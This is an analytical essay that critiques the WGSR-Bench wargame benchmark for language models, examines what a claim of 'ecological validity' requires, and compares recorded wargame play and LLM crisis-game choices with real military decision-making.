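Coalition games come out worst if each category is judged by its best model. Claude 3.7 leads in non-cooperative games with 61.5, which narrows the gap there to 30.0 points. The gap for coalition games is then the largest, but only 0.3 points larger than that for sequential games. Claude 3.7 drops markedly in coalition games, to 50.6, but Gemini 2.5 did worst in non-cooperative games. The four models have no common weakness, and the table gives no reason to build coalition modules first.

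Yin and colleagues write of the "consistent superiority of AI models over regular humans", but Gemini 2.5 scored 15 points below the average group. They attribute its 30-point deficit against GPT-4.1 to architecture and specialised training. However, their test didn't vary architecture or training, and Google and OpenAI haven't published enough for outsiders to compare the two models' designs. A technical failure, such as answers in a format the judge couldn't read, would also produce a very low score.

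Yin and colleagues provide no table for some of the most specific numbers in this part. They report that models handle sequences of 50 to 100 steps with 60 to 70 percent accuracy and fall to 35 to 40 percent beyond 150 steps, but they break the scores down by kind of game, not by length. They also say, without describing an experiment for either claim, that the best models reach only 45 percent of expert performance when a plan has to change mid-game, and that early experiments with a modified model design brought gains of 15 to 20 percent in simple cases with several agents.

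The reported task lengths are also hard to reconcile with the platform. According to this part of the paper, complete campaigns take 150 to 250 steps and the longest sequence has 361, but a MiaoSuan match can run to 2,880 steps. The two counts may use different units, such as decisions in one and clock ticks in the other.

### The volunteers

For the policy part, the roughly 150 volunteers first watched slide presentations of the situation and the objectives. They then played several interactive rounds, making decisions and seeing the consequences. Finally, they analysed the game, explaining their reasoning and identifying the key decisions.

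A model that answers written questions doesn't play the interactive rounds. Yin and colleagues say that people and models faced identical scenarios. The questions may have been identical, but someone who has just seen an ambush destroy their vehicle knows something about the position that isn't in the text. The paper doesn't make clear which of the volunteers' answers counted towards their scores. If those answers came after the interactive rounds, part of the human lead comes from practice. To separate practice from skill, a second group could have answered the questions without playing first, or the models could have played the same rounds.

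The gaps between the human groups also vary across the parts of the benchmark. Elite players beat the next group by 11.6 points on policy, but on opponent modelling the professionals lead the elite group by only 0.2 points. Perhaps reading an opponent's temperament takes less wargame training than writing a good plan, or the opponent-modelling questions were too easy to separate good players from very good ones. The result tables don't give the size of each group or how much its members varied, so it's impossible to tell how reliable these differences are.

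Ordinary people beat the best model by almost 29 points at opponent modelling but lost to GPT-4.1 by 15 points at policy. The two parts used different models, so this may reflect GPT-4.1's strengths. The scoring may also explain it. In the opponent part, volunteers only had to pick an answer, but in the policy part they also had to write plans for a judge that gives marks for completeness and clarity. A volunteer who types "send the squad, keep the vehicle back" may have the same plan as GPT-4.1 but score much lower. Comparing people and models on the multiple-choice policy questions alone could test this.

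### What the paper leaves out

The missing information about how Yin and colleagues chose replays and moments, and how they set and checked the answer keys, affects the three parts of the benchmark differently. The spatial answers are fairly reliable because the log records every unit's position. The opponent answers depend entirely on how someone labelled the players. The policy answers depend heavily on who wrote the reference plans, or on whose moves they came from.

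Yin and colleagues also don't report what share of the questions comes from games played by AI agents. If the share is large, the prediction task may partly test how well a model predicts another program's actions, and the policy references may reflect that program's tendencies. Breaking down the scores by type of player would show whether this matters, and the archive presumably records who played each match.

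The most important omission is a test of the claim that the replays ensure ecological validity. Yin and colleagues didn't compare benchmark scores with performance in any real setting. The closest they come is the ranking of people on the policy part, where elite players beat experts and experts beat average volunteers. This ranking is some support, since a test of strategy would be suspect if beginners beat experts on it, but a quiz on MiaoSuan's rules could produce the same ranking.

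Yin and colleagues could have made a stronger check using MiaoSuan itself. Some of the volunteers may have match records there. If those who scored well on the questions also won more of their games, the questions would at least predict play in the game they came from. The team did have an agent driven by a language model play matches on MiaoSuan, but that model, from the Chinese AI company Zhipu, isn't among the named models that were tested on the policy or opponent questions.

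### No rerun on newer models

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published results for newer models on WGSR-Bench. There seems to be no public copy of the 1,208 questions, which would explain the lack of results. Keeping the questions private makes it harder for models to learn the answers in training, but it also prevents outsiders from counting the situation-analysis questions, checking the answer keys for errors or scoring the policy answers with a different judge.

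In a later paper on WARBENCH, Li and colleagues discuss WGSR-Bench but test their nine models on their own scenarios. They class WGSR-Bench among tests of "historical causal reasoning", although its battles come from wargames. They also write that it "entirely omits" legal compliance, but their comparison table gives it partial credit for ethics. That rating seems about right, since WGSR-Bench's scoring system checks policy answers against ethical guidelines. The table also gives it partial credit for fog of war and for testing explicit reasoning, and none for time limits or for models small enough to run in the field.

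The most similar benchmarks that test newer models use different tasks. Kimi-K2-Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came first in the live matches of *Beyond Scaling*. *GENSTRAT* (2026) tests models up to GPT-6 Astra on strategy games generated for the benchmark. Gemini 2.5 Pro finished in the middle of the *GENSTRAT* ranking against much newer models, so the 30.0 for "Gemini 2.5" on the policy questions looks more like a fault in the test run than a measure of the model. The comparison is loose, because the games differ and Yin and colleagues don't specify in their results which version of Gemini 2.5 they used.

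Yin and colleagues expected models to reach a professional level on the policy part, a score of 80 or more, within two or three development cycles. They thought the elite level, above 90, would require breakthroughs in long-range planning and in reasoning about several agents. AI companies have released several new generations of models in the eighteen months since, but only someone with the questions can rerun the benchmark and test the forecast.

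## What does a claim of ecological validity require?

The psychologist Egon Brunswik coined the phrase "ecological validity" in the 1940s for the correlation between a cue and the thing it indicates. Other psychologists later confused it with another of his ideas, about how to choose the situations in an experiment, and then used it for almost any resemblance to everyday life. Yin and colleagues use it in this loose modern way when they say that replays ensure the ecological validity of WGSR-Bench. Brunswik's two ideas help to work out what such a claim requires.

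### Clues and the facts behind them

Brunswik saw perception as guessing hidden facts from unreliable clues. Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020), in *The Reality of "Real-Life" Neuroscience*, explain his "lens model" with the example of judging a stranger's age. The observer can't see the age itself, only cues such as hair colour, skin, posture and clothing. Three correlations link the fact, the cues and the judgement:

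- Ecological validity is the correlation between a cue and the fact, for instance between grey hair and age.
- Cue utilisation is the correlation between a cue and the observer's judgements, which shows how heavily the observer relies on it.
- Achievement is the correlation between the judgements and the fact.

The same correlations apply to the invented match in which Red's player has to guess where Blue's tank is hiding. Suppose someone collects 100 woods from recorded matches, and 50 of those woods hide a tank. The player can't see into a wood but knows whether it has a clear view of the village and whether Red spotted a tank nearby in the last 100 steps. Each of these two cues is present for 50 of the woods. These numbers are invented too.

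| Cue | Tanks in the 50 woods with the cue | Tanks in the 50 woods without it | Ecological validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear view of the village | 40 | 10 | 0.6 |
| Recent sighting nearby | 30 | 20 | 0.2 |

Because the tanks and both cues each split the woods in half, the correlation equals the difference between two proportions. For the view it is 40/50 − 10/50 = 0.6, and for the sighting it is 30/50 − 20/50 = 0.2. A player who relies only on recent sightings has a cue utilisation of 1 for sightings but an achievement of 0.2, and judges 60 of the 100 woods correctly. A player who relies only on the view has an achievement of 0.6 and judges 80 correctly.

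In this original sense, ecological validity is a property of a cue in a particular environment, not of a test. A clear view might have an ecological validity of 0.6 on one wargame platform and much less on another, or in a real valley where tanks can't reach half the woods.

### Sampling situations

An experimenter can change these correlations without meaning to. Holleman and colleagues describe rat experiments from Brunswik's day in which the food was always on the same side or behind a door of the same colour. Door colour then correlated perfectly with food, and such perfect correlations are rare outside a laboratory.

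Brunswik's remedy was representative design, which means sampling test situations from the setting to which the results are meant to apply. His former student Hammond (1998) describes it in *Representative Design* as ordinary sampling theory, applied consistently. He complains that psychologists had a double standard. To study how well people judge character, they would recruit up to several hundred judges but show them only one person to assess. They could generalise from those judges to others, but had no grounds for generalising from the one person assessed to people in general.

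Representative design matters for replays because a test made entirely of genuine positions can still be a badly distorted sample. Suppose the test-maker picks the 20 woods that would most surprise an experienced player, to make the questions interesting. Ten of them hide a tank despite having no view of the village, and the other ten have a perfect view and are empty. In this test, the correlation between having a view and hiding a tank is −1. The player who was right about 80 woods in 100 now gets all 20 wrong, and checking the questions one by one would reveal nothing wrong with them. Yin and colleagues don't report how they chose their moments, so readers can't tell whether WGSR-Bench has this problem.

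One of two objections to representative design that Hammond discusses is that it can't be done, because nobody can sample situations the way pollsters sample voters. He thought that recordings were already solving this problem. Researchers could replay radar tapes to weather forecasters, for example, and he expected that medical, aviation and military data could be used the same way. This comes close to proposing replay-based tests, but radar tapes record the same weather that forecasters have to forecast, while a sample of wargame replays represents play in a simulator.

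The other objection is that experimenters often don't want to generalise and only want to test a hypothesis under controlled conditions. Hammond calls this an impasse. The experimenters' position is respectable, but test-makers who advertise ecological validity can't take it, because they are claiming that their results generalise.

### How the phrase came to mean realism

According to Hammond, the meaning of "ecological validity" shifted in about the early 1970s, when somebody he couldn't identify began using the term for the hope that laboratory results would hold outside the laboratory. The change became famous through a quarrel about memory research. Kvavilashvili and Ellis, in *Ecological validity and the real-life/laboratory controversy in memory research*, trace much of that quarrel to a 1978 talk by Ulric Neisser. He complained that a century of psychological research on word lists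 and nonsense syllables lacked ecological validity and had neglected matters such as why people forget appointments.

Banaji and Crowder (1989) answered that an obsession with realistic methods can compromise genuine accomplishments. They mocked the critics by imagining an "everyday chemistry movement" whose members prefer rising dough and curdling sauces to laboratory work.

Kvavilashvili and Ellis think that the two camps disagreed less than they supposed, and they collect evidence that methods don't have to be lifelike to produce useful results. In 1885 Hermann Ebbinghaus found that a forgotten list of nonsense syllables takes fewer repetitions to learn a second time. About a century later, other researchers found the same effect with forgotten celebrity names. Another early experiment with nonsense syllables showed that people remember more if they spread their practice over many days,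 and this also held for postal workers learning to type postcodes.

Realistic studies, on the other hand, can fail. Some researchers asked people to make a phone call or send a postcard on a set date during their normal lives. The task was natural, but the researchers couldn't control who used a reminder, or tell who remembered but didn't bother.

Kvavilashvili and Ellis divide ecological validity into representativeness, which is how closely a study corresponds to everyday life, and generalisability, which is whether its results hold there. They consider generalisability more important. If they are right, a test of strategic reasoning can't be judged merely by whether it has a detailed map or, like the prisoner's dilemma, no map at all. Researchers have to check whether its scores predict performance outside the test.

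### Resemblance and prediction

Anyone who wants to assess resemblance needs to specify what should resemble what. *The 'Real-World Approach' and Its Problems* (Holleman, Hooge and colleagues, 2020) discusses a scheme that Mark Schmuckler proposed in 2001, which treats the materials, the task and the setting as separate dimensions. In the invented test item, the materials are the position around the village, which arose in an actual match. The task is to choose a letter from A to D, whereas a player gives orders and a commander may have to work out the options first. The setting is a written question with no time limit and no opponent. Taking the position from a replay makes the materials more realistic but does not change the task or the setting.

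Clinical psychologists also distinguish verisimilitude from veridicality, which need different kinds of evidence. Verisimilitude is how closely a test's demands resemble those of the real task, which is a matter of judgement. Veridicality is how well test scores predict performance in the real task, and establishing it requires data. *Utilizing Technology to Enhance the Ecological Validity of Cognitive and Functional Assessments* (Horan, Moore and colleagues, 2024) applies both ideas to tests for people with schizophrenia.

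The traditional tests look nothing like daily life. In one, the patient sorts cards with coloured shapes on them. Yet the tests have some veridicality, since their scores correlate with everyday functioning at 0.20 to 0.30. Squaring those correlations shows that the scores account for about 4 to 9 percent of the differences in everyday functioning between patients.

In newer tests, patients shop with real groceries, pay bills or follow instructions in a shopping centre. These tests often improve the predictions, but Horan and colleagues stress that greater verisimilitude doesn't guarantee greater veridicality. Verisimilitude can also decline as daily life changes. In one widely used test from the 1990s, patients ring directory assistance on a landline and pay a bill by cheque. The weapons data in a wargame can go out of date in the same way.

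The argument that replays make a test ecologically valid is a claim about verisimilitude, namely that positions from contested matches look more like real decisions than puzzles do. A claim of veridicality, that test results predict real performance, would also require measuring how the same people or models perform in the real task, and Yin and colleagues have no such measurement.

### Is the phrase empty?

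Holleman and colleagues go further and argue that "ecological validity" is too ill-defined to be useful. Researchers rarely explain what they mean by it, so one can call an experiment ecologically valid while another says it isn't, and no one can show that either is wrong.

They illustrate this with a dispute from the end of the nineteenth century. Edward Thorndike studied learning by shutting hungry cats in boxes they could open by pushing a latch. Wesley Mills objected that cats in small enclosures can't be expected to act naturally. Thorndike replied that Mills had called the situations unnatural without naming any concrete fault in them. To name one, Mills would have had to specify which behaviour he considered natural for a cat, and in what setting.

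A wargame's complexity doesn't support a claim of ecological validity, because complexity depends on who is judging it. Vision researchers often use a blurry striped patch as a stimulus. They consider it simple because a short formula describes it, but the brain's response to it is still not fully understood, and volunteers in the scanner find it boring. Likewise, a wargame can be complex in ways that a real command is not.

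Holleman and colleagues recommend naming a particular context instead of talking about the real world. They discuss a study of how often people look at each other while baking a cake together. The researchers compared their results with those of other "real-world" studies and concluded that they couldn't generalise about any given real-world interaction. Holleman and colleagues reply that no such category of behaviour exists. Instead, there is attention while baking a cake, in a waiting room or at a garage sale, and researchers can investigate what these have in common.

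Yin and colleagues' paper on WGSR-Bench is open to the same criticism. It mentions strategic choice in settings as different as great-power competition and commodity pricing, and no sample of situations could represent both. A more useful target would be a specific situation, such as a battalion commander who has fifteen minutes to choose the next move, with a map and radio reports from three companies.

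Defenders of the phrase "ecological validity" concede much of this. The entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science acknowledges that researchers use it as a "checkbox" to approve their own work or a "cudgel" against other people's. But the entry points out that meanings change and that this need not be a problem. Researchers have often come to understand their methods better by discussing the setting, the stimuli and the responses separately.

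Nastase, Goldstein and Hasson (2020), in *Keep it real*, defend the use of natural samples more than the term "ecological validity". They argue that brains deal with many interacting variables, so results from experiments that isolate two or three may not hold elsewhere. They cite face-recognition software, which works well after training on photographs with varied lighting, angles and expressions but would fail badly if trained only on carefully controlled portraits. They also admit that in natural samples causes are hard to disentangle and rare events hardly appear.

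A test-maker who claims ecological validity has to name a setting, because a "natural" mix of situations is always the mix found in a particular setting. This is true even though, as the defenders rightly say, nobody needs to go back to Brunswik's definition. Nastase and colleagues themselves advise researchers to sample from the contexts of the behaviour they want to study, which is very close to what Holleman and colleagues ask for.

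### The idea in AI evaluation

de Vries, Bahdanau and Manning (2020), in *Towards Ecologically Valid Research on Language User Interfaces*, applied the idea to AI systems that people instruct in ordinary language. They define ecological validity as the degree to which findings generalise to naturally occurring scenarios, and they propose a procedure with four steps:

1. Find a group of people who would benefit from such a system for a particular task.
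2. Record them doing the task with a simulated system, in which a human operator carries out their requests.
3. Train a model on the recordings.
4. Have people from the same group use the model, and measure how satisfied they are.

A replay-based test usually starts from the other end. The archive already exists, and the test-maker then looks for something that it might represent.

De Vries and colleagues list artificial tasks and data from people who aren't the intended users among the common departures from their procedure. For example, one large collection of questions about photographs was partly inspired by the needs of blind people, but its makers gathered the questions from sighted workers, who were told to stump a smart robot. A blind person would ask a question to get information, such as what a label says.

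Most of the artificial tasks they criticise are games that researchers invented, such as one in which a player finds a hidden object in a picture by asking yes-or-no questions. They make an exception for popular games and think that Minecraft could be an excellent platform for realistic tasks. MiaoSuan might also qualify, because tens of thousands of people have played on it. That would support claims about how well a model plays on MiaoSuan, but not claims about military decisions.

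Representative design has also been tried directly on language models, in medicine. Kopka, Napierala and colleagues (2024), in *The RepVig framework for designing use-case specific representative vignettes*, studied tests of whether software can tell people when to go to an emergency room, see a doctor or stay at home. Most earlier tests used 45 cases that clinicians had written using textbooks and similar sources. Kopka and colleagues wanted cases from people actually wondering what to do, so they collected two weeks of posts from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors questions. They drew posts at random, removed unsuitable ones, and filled quotas that matched the symptoms people usually enter into such software. Two physicians agreed on the right advice for each of the resulting 45 cases.

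Of 12 symptom-checking apps, the one that ranked first on the old cases ranked seventh on the new ones. Five language models from late 2023, all since replaced, averaged 57.8 percent on the old cases and 67.6 percent on the new ones. The case counts in this table are inferred from the published percentages.

| Right advice | Old cases | Models' accuracy | New cases | Models' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
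| Emergency room | 15 | 66.7% | 2 | 50.0% |
| See a doctor | 15 | 88.0% | 30 | 95.3% |
| Stay at home | 15 | 18.7% | 13 | 6.2% |
| All | 45 | 57.8% | 45 | 67.6% |

The models did worse on two of the three kinds of case, but their overall score rose by almost ten points. Nearly all of the rise comes from the change in the mix of cases. With the old accuracies and the new numbers of cases, the overall score would be (2 × 66.7 + 30 × 88.0 + 13 × 18.7) / 45, or 67.0 percent. A program that always recommended seeing a doctor would get 30 of the 45 new cases right, or 66.7 percent, which is only slightly below the five models' average.

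WGSR-Bench's overall scores also depend on its mix of question types, because models did far better on spatial questions than on situation analysis.

The medical study also shows that representative sampling can leave too few rare cases to test. Two emergencies are not nearly enough to measure how well a model recognises emergencies, which is probably what users care about most. The usual solution is to include extra examples of rare cases and then give them less weight. In the example of the woods, surprises make up 20 percent of all cases. On a test with 20 surprising woods and 20 ordinary ones, the player who goes by the view would get all the surprising ones wrong and all the ordinary ones right, an unweighted score of 50 percent. Weighting each group by its share of all cases gives 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 100, or 80 percent, the same as for the full hundred.

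Kopka and colleagues showed that the choice of cases matters, but they didn't check which set better predicts how the software performs for real users. The argument for preferring the new set therefore still depends on how they sampled it.

Few AI benchmarks involve this much work. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for language models. The benchmarks came from three machine-learning conferences between 2018 and 2024 and three language-processing conferences between 2020 and 2024, so WGSR-Bench is too recent to be among them. The review is mainly about construct validity, which is how far a score is evidence about the ability it is said to measure. Bean and colleagues treat ecological validity as one part of this, but a test can have ecological validity without having construct validity overall. For example, a test of MiaoSuan's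 rules could predict success on MiaoSuan very well and still be poor evidence of strategic reasoning.

Under 10 percent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a working database query to answer someone's question. In 28.5 percent, all the tasks were artificial. About 55 benchmarks (12.3 percent) drew their items only from readily available data, and another 27.0 percent did so in part. Only 17.1 percent used any random sampling. About half offered some evidence of construct validity, and 31.2 percent included a comparison with a more realistic setting.

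Readily available data can reflect choices made for its original purpose that are easy to overlook. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that forbids calculators and so uses numbers that are easy to work with. A model's score on that exam doesn't predict how it handles harder numbers. Under Bean and colleagues' classification, a benchmark that Yin and colleagues built from their own institute's archive would probably count as at least partly based on readily available data. That would be ordinary for the field and doesn't make the benchmark bad, but the convenience of the data isn't evidence that the benchmark is valid.

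Li, Hagar and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Real-World Validity in Generative AI Benchmarks*, argue that tests built from existing records, such as bug reports on a software site, are easy to produce, but that without input from users nobody has confirmed that they reflect realistic use. They brought 23 journalism professionals together for a day to discuss what a test of AI for newsrooms should contain. Developers of a wargame test could likewise ask serving officers which of its questions they might ever face.

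### Requirements for a replay-based test

To claim ecological validity for a set of questions from replays, a test-maker must meet four requirements. The extent to which an archive can meet these requirements by itself depends mainly on how the test-maker meets the first.

1. Name the target setting, including who decides, about what, with what resources and in how much time. An archive can't do this for the test-maker. The easiest target for it to support is play on its own platform, and Yin and colleagues could have made that more modest claim.

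2. Match the players, information, options and stakes to that setting.
   - Players: an archive can identify its tournament winners if it keeps records of who played, but it can't turn them into commanders.
   - Information: this is where an archive is strongest, because it can reconstruct exactly what one side could see at a given moment. Whether a commander would know as much is a separate matter.
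   - Options: the archive contains only moves that the software allowed.
   - Stakes: the players risked a defeat in a game, and no amount of data changes that.

The match should extend to the thinking involved. *Assessing the ecological validity of soundscape reproduction in different laboratory settings*, a study of recorded sound, lists as one condition that the task should call on similar mental processes. Recognising the best of four written plans may not use the same mental processes as devising a plan. Judging how closely wargames match military decisions on all these points requires evidence from outside the archive.

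3. Sample situations in proportion to how often they occur in the target setting, or weight the scores to the same effect. For play on the platform, a large archive can do this alone. The test-maker draws matches and moments at random, adds extra examples of rare situations, and adjusts the weights. For military operations, the proportions have to come from somewhere else, such as records of exercises or campaigns. More replays wouldn't help, since a million matches would only give a more precise picture of what happens on the platform.

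4. Show that scores predict performance in the target setting. If the target is the platform, the archive already holds half of the evidence, in the players' match results. For any other target, researchers must measure the same people or models twice, once on the questions and once in the setting itself, and compare the results.

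## How close are recorded wargames to real military decisions?

Yin and colleagues write in the benchmark paper that the questions drawn from MiaoSuan reflect "actual military decision-making scenarios". The recorded players' moves may differ from those a commander would have made, depending on who was playing and what they stood to gain or lose.

### Who plays

*China's military-civil fusion aids the growth of wargames* (Cociani, c. 2021) reports that computer wargames have become popular in China among university students, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), think tanks and research institutes. The government promotes yearly competitions to teach the public about defence. The games also serve to educate officers, develop AI and recruit young graduates. None of these purposes requires players to behave as commanders would in a war, and a student who hopes to impress a recruiter mainly needs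 to win.

The best-documented competitions are the national ones that CICC, the professional society for command and control, has held every year since 2016. Wang reports that the entrants come mainly from military academies and research institutions, but doesn't say how many are cadets, officers or engineers. Only one of the six events in Wang's table for 2025 is a plain computer contest between people. Two others test algorithms, one pairs people with AI systems, and one, on long-range naval strikes, focuses on large AI models. The last is an educational board-game contest about the Second World War in China. These events don't run on MiaoSuan, so their entrants are only a rough guide to who plays there.

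Yin and colleagues give the number of participants and organisations for MiaoSuan but not the participants' occupations. The volunteers who took the benchmark suggest whom the institute could recruit. They came from colleges and universities and, for the situational awareness questions, from military academies and gaming communities. The lowest group knew some game theory but had little practical experience. The elite group included national-level competitive players and instructors in military strategy. Both may play MiaoSuan very well, but the competitive players may not have studied command as the instructors have.

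Even an archive of games between officers would contain little experience of war. China Brief's *Learning Without Fighting* (2019) notes that China hasn't been at war since its 1979 conflict with Vietnam, and describes wargaming as one way the PLA prepares without that experience. A soldier who was 20 in 1979 turned 67 in 2026, so nearly all the Chinese officers who play today must have learned about war from training, books and other games.

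### Programs in the same pool

AI agents are a small minority of the players on MiaoSuan, but they could account for a large share of the matches because programs can play without rest. If each side has one player, 400,000 replays contain 800,000 player slots. If 40,000 people played ten matches each, they would fill half of those slots, and 1,000 programs could fill the other half by playing 400 matches each.

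In their 2023 survey, Yin and colleagues write that dozens of teams, and in some years a hundred or more, have entered programs in Chinese wargame contests since 2017. The best programs go on to play against people or alongside them. Developers usually write the programs by hand, turning the tactics of strong players into fixed rules. The programs then apply these rules, such as when to hide a tank in a wood, to positions that the people who devised them never saw. Yin and colleagues describe the programs as rather stiff and slow to adapt.

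The Institute of Automation's AlphaWar combines learning from examples with playing against itself. In 2020 it passed what its developers call a Turing test, in which professional-level players who faced it couldn't tell it was a machine. Chen reports in *Chinese AI plays war games like a human*, a 2023 newspaper article, that some of the strategists who failed to identify it had played many rounds with or against it. Players and experts also rated AlphaWar against the top-ranked human in a MiaoSuan Cup test event, on qualities such as use of terrain and speed of reaction. AlphaWar trailed the best people in coordinating units and using weapons.

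AlphaWar's result in this test may show how little of a commander's situation the game includes, as well as how human the program's play is. Players see units move and fire on a map, which gives them few clues to who is on the other side. They can't see hesitation, fear for the soldiers or an argument with a superior, and a program needs none of these to pass. The result may therefore be weak evidence that a good program's moves can stand in for a person's.

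Programs also win often. According to China Brief, the institute's earlier program, Prophet 1.0, beat human teams seven games to one in September 2017 and three to one that December. Xiao Yi, a program from China's rocket-building academy, reportedly beat people six to two in April 2018. Together, the two programs won 16 of 20 games. These matches are too few and too old to show how people and programs compare today. Still, a test-maker who treats the winner's move as the right answer may often be using a program's move.

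Mixing the records can reverse what they seem to show about people. In the invented match, Red must take a village while a tank hides nearby. Suppose the archive has 300 matches with that position.

| Red's player | Matches | Flew the drone first | Sent the squad in first |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| One program | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Total | 300 | 70 | 230 |

Most human players flew the drone, but Red sent in the squad in 77 percent of the replays. To study how people decide, a test-maker has to leave out the program's 200 matches. People's moves against programs can also mislead, because a player who has learned that a program always hides in the same wood will stop scouting elsewhere.

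Yin and colleagues want the questions to reflect military decisions, so they need to report who made the recorded moves. If the aim were only to find good play, a strong program's moves might be more useful than an average person's.

### A tournament and a war

A tournament differs from both a training exercise and combat, but the same differences don't matter equally for each. The table describes typical cases.

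| | Tournament | Training exercise | Combat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Win under the scoring rules | Learn, and often earn a good assessment | Carry out a mission within a larger war |
| Deaths | None | None intended | Soldiers and often civilians |
| End | Fixed in advance | Usually fixed in advance | Unknown |
| Practice | Many attempts at one scenario | Sometimes on familiar ground | One attempt |
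| Information | Whatever the software shows | Reports from people, some late or wrong | The same, plus enemy deception |
| Superiors | An order in the briefing | Present, and free to intervene | Present, and free to change the mission |

None of this matters to someone who only wants to know how well a model plays on MiaoSuan. For comparisons with combat, the scoring and the absence of deaths probably matter most. If casualties don't affect the score, as in China's 2024 national final, Red can use its infantry squad as bait without losing points. If the hidden tank fires at the squad, it reveals its position, and the vehicle on the hill can shoot back. The winner who sent the squad in on foot may have intended this trade. An instructor in a training exercise can ask the player to justify it, but in combat the squad might die, and the commander would have to live with the decision and answer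 for it.

A known end time encourages another kind of unrealistic decision. Whoever holds the village at step 1,800 wins the invented match, so Red can send in every remaining unit at step 1,790, even though Blue could retake the village by step 1,900. Exercises usually have a fixed end too, so this habit might help an officer look good in one, but in a war the officer could lose both the village and the units.

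Repeated practice can make replays less representative of settings in which the decision-maker faces a new problem. MiaoSuan's archive has so many replays per scenario that some players may have fought over the same village dozens of times. They would know the favourite hiding places from memory, whereas a commander in unfamiliar country has to work out likely ones from the map.

An exercise with real staff and radios reproduces some of the trouble that partial reports cause in combat. Players of a computer wargame usually avoid this trouble. Command is also simpler in a tournament. In the 2024 final, each side had one commander and two operators who carried out orders. A fictional headquarters assigned the tasks in the briefing but left the deployments and planning to the players. Officers in a larger exercise may have to persuade a superior, wait for permission or coordinate with a neighbouring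 unit that has its own plan.

Wargames also encourage players to act. League and Dawson, who study defence problems at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, say this bias is strong and "runs contrary to reality". People who have set aside an evening for a match want something to happen. In the invented test question, staying on the hill until the tank appears is the dullest option, but a cautious commander might choose it. If so, an archive would underrepresent that choice however many matches it held.

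A game's purpose can change the decisions made in it, even with the same players and map. War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, quotes a *Scientific American* correspondent who watched officers play at the college in 1914. The correspondent wrote that they were playing not "to see who will win, but to get results and experience", and that they hoped to profit from their mistakes. An officer in such a game can try a doubtful plan to find out why it fails, while a tournament player who does that loses the match.

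### What a game can show

Defenders of wargames usually argue that players exercise real judgement even though the war is invented. Panda and Reddie (2026) make this case for games about nuclear crises in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (*War on the Rocks*). No two states have ever fought a nuclear war with each other, so researchers can't study how leaders made decisions in one. They can instead put experienced people into an invented crisis, with incomplete information and an opponent, and record how they handle it. The players bring their professional knowledge, beliefs and tolerance for risk. Panda and Reddie think a game is arguably more realistic than a survey, because decisions in a game have consequences.

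Perla's definition of a wargame centres on human decisions, an emphasis he used to distinguish wargames from training exercises and operations research, according to Wang. James Dunnigan, who wrote a well-known wargames handbook, put more weight on realism and saw wargames as a way to understand possible futures through historical patterns. On Perla's view, a replay should be judged mainly by whether a person faced a real choice, and on Dunnigan's, also by whether the map, forces and rules resemble an actual conflict.

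MiaoSuan's matches between people meet part of Perla's standard, since the players had to decide against a thinking opponent without seeing everything. But Panda and Reddie say in their defence that a game's value also lies in how and why the players decided, especially when they play it only once or twice, and they call the discussion afterwards essential. A replay leaves out both the players' reasons and that discussion. The log looks the same whether Red's player kept the vehicle on the hill for fear of a hidden tank or forgot about the vehicle.

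Test-makers could recover some of the reasoning by interviewing players right after a match. Yin and colleagues did something like this with the volunteers for the policy questions, but they don't mention that the archive includes any such explanations.

Wang makes the stronger claim that well-designed wargames have "predictive capabilities regarding warfare outcomes", but doesn't compare any game with a later war. The paper's validation plans involve collecting reports on winning competition entries and on other wargames, which would test one set of games against another. Panda and Reddie make the more modest claim that games help people examine human judgement, and their evidence is mostly their own experience as wargamers.

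Some wargames are meant to work like experiments, with repeated runs and controlled conditions, but League and Dawson say most of those they have reviewed didn't adequately measure statistical significance, account for bias or run enough comparisons. Players also have different backgrounds, and their state of mind changes from day to day. MiaoSuan's 400,000 matches help with the problem of small samples, but they all used one kind of scoring, so they can't show what the players would have done under another.

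### Language models and security experts

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared people and language models in a crisis game. The human players were 214 people with backgrounds in academia, intelligence, the military or government, divided into 48 teams. Each team advised the US President in a fictional 2026 crisis involving an American carrier group and many small Chinese militia vessels near the Taiwan Strait. The President's priorities, in order, were to protect American service members, limit damage to the carrier group and avoid escalation.

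The game had two moves:

1. The team recommended when American forces should fire and how they should use a new AI-enabled weapon. Lamparth and colleagues randomly varied the weapon's stated accuracy and the crew's level of training.
2. The President had used the weapon in automatic mode, whatever the team had advised, and a misfire had caused Chinese casualties. China then either escalated or tried to preserve the status quo, again at random, and the team recommended a response.

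The two moves offered 21 possible actions in total, and a team could choose several. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game separately. In the main comparison, a single model wrote out a discussion among six imaginary advisers and then gave their decision. Lamparth and colleagues ran 80 games for each set-up.

The people and the models made broadly similar choices. China's behaviour affected the decisions of the people and all three models, while the weapon's accuracy had no significant effect on any of them. The newer models matched people on fewer actions. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as people did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o.

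"About as often" here means the difference wasn't statistically significant, which is weaker than showing the frequencies were equal. For an action that half the teams choose, a simple comparison of 48 human games with 80 model games has a 95 percent margin of about 18 percentage points, so a model could choose that action 15 points more often than people and still count as a match.

The counts of matching actions also changed between versions of the study, so they are a poor basis for ranking the models. In the conference version, with 107 people in 21 teams, Lamparth and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 matched people on 13 actions and GPT-4 on 8. There were more matches in the version with 214 people, even though a larger sample normally makes differences easier to detect and so should reduce the number of matches.

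All three models recommended "hold fire unless fired upon" more often than people did. GPT-4 and GPT-4o also more often recommended letting the AI weapon select targets while a human decided whether to fire. After the misfire, all three more often recommended raising domestic defence production. GPT-3.5 also favoured calling up reserves or starting a draft, and GPT-4o favoured special operations.

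The simulated discussions were much less human than the decisions. The imaginary advisers made short statements and rarely disagreed, which Lamparth and colleagues call a "farcical harmony". Telling a model that every adviser was a strict pacifist, or that every one was an aggressive sociopath, did not significantly change its choices. Models can evidently produce a mix of decisions similar to that of human players without reproducing the differences between people that Panda and Reddie want games to reveal. This evidence is from 2024, and all three models are now obsolete. Newer ones may write better arguments.

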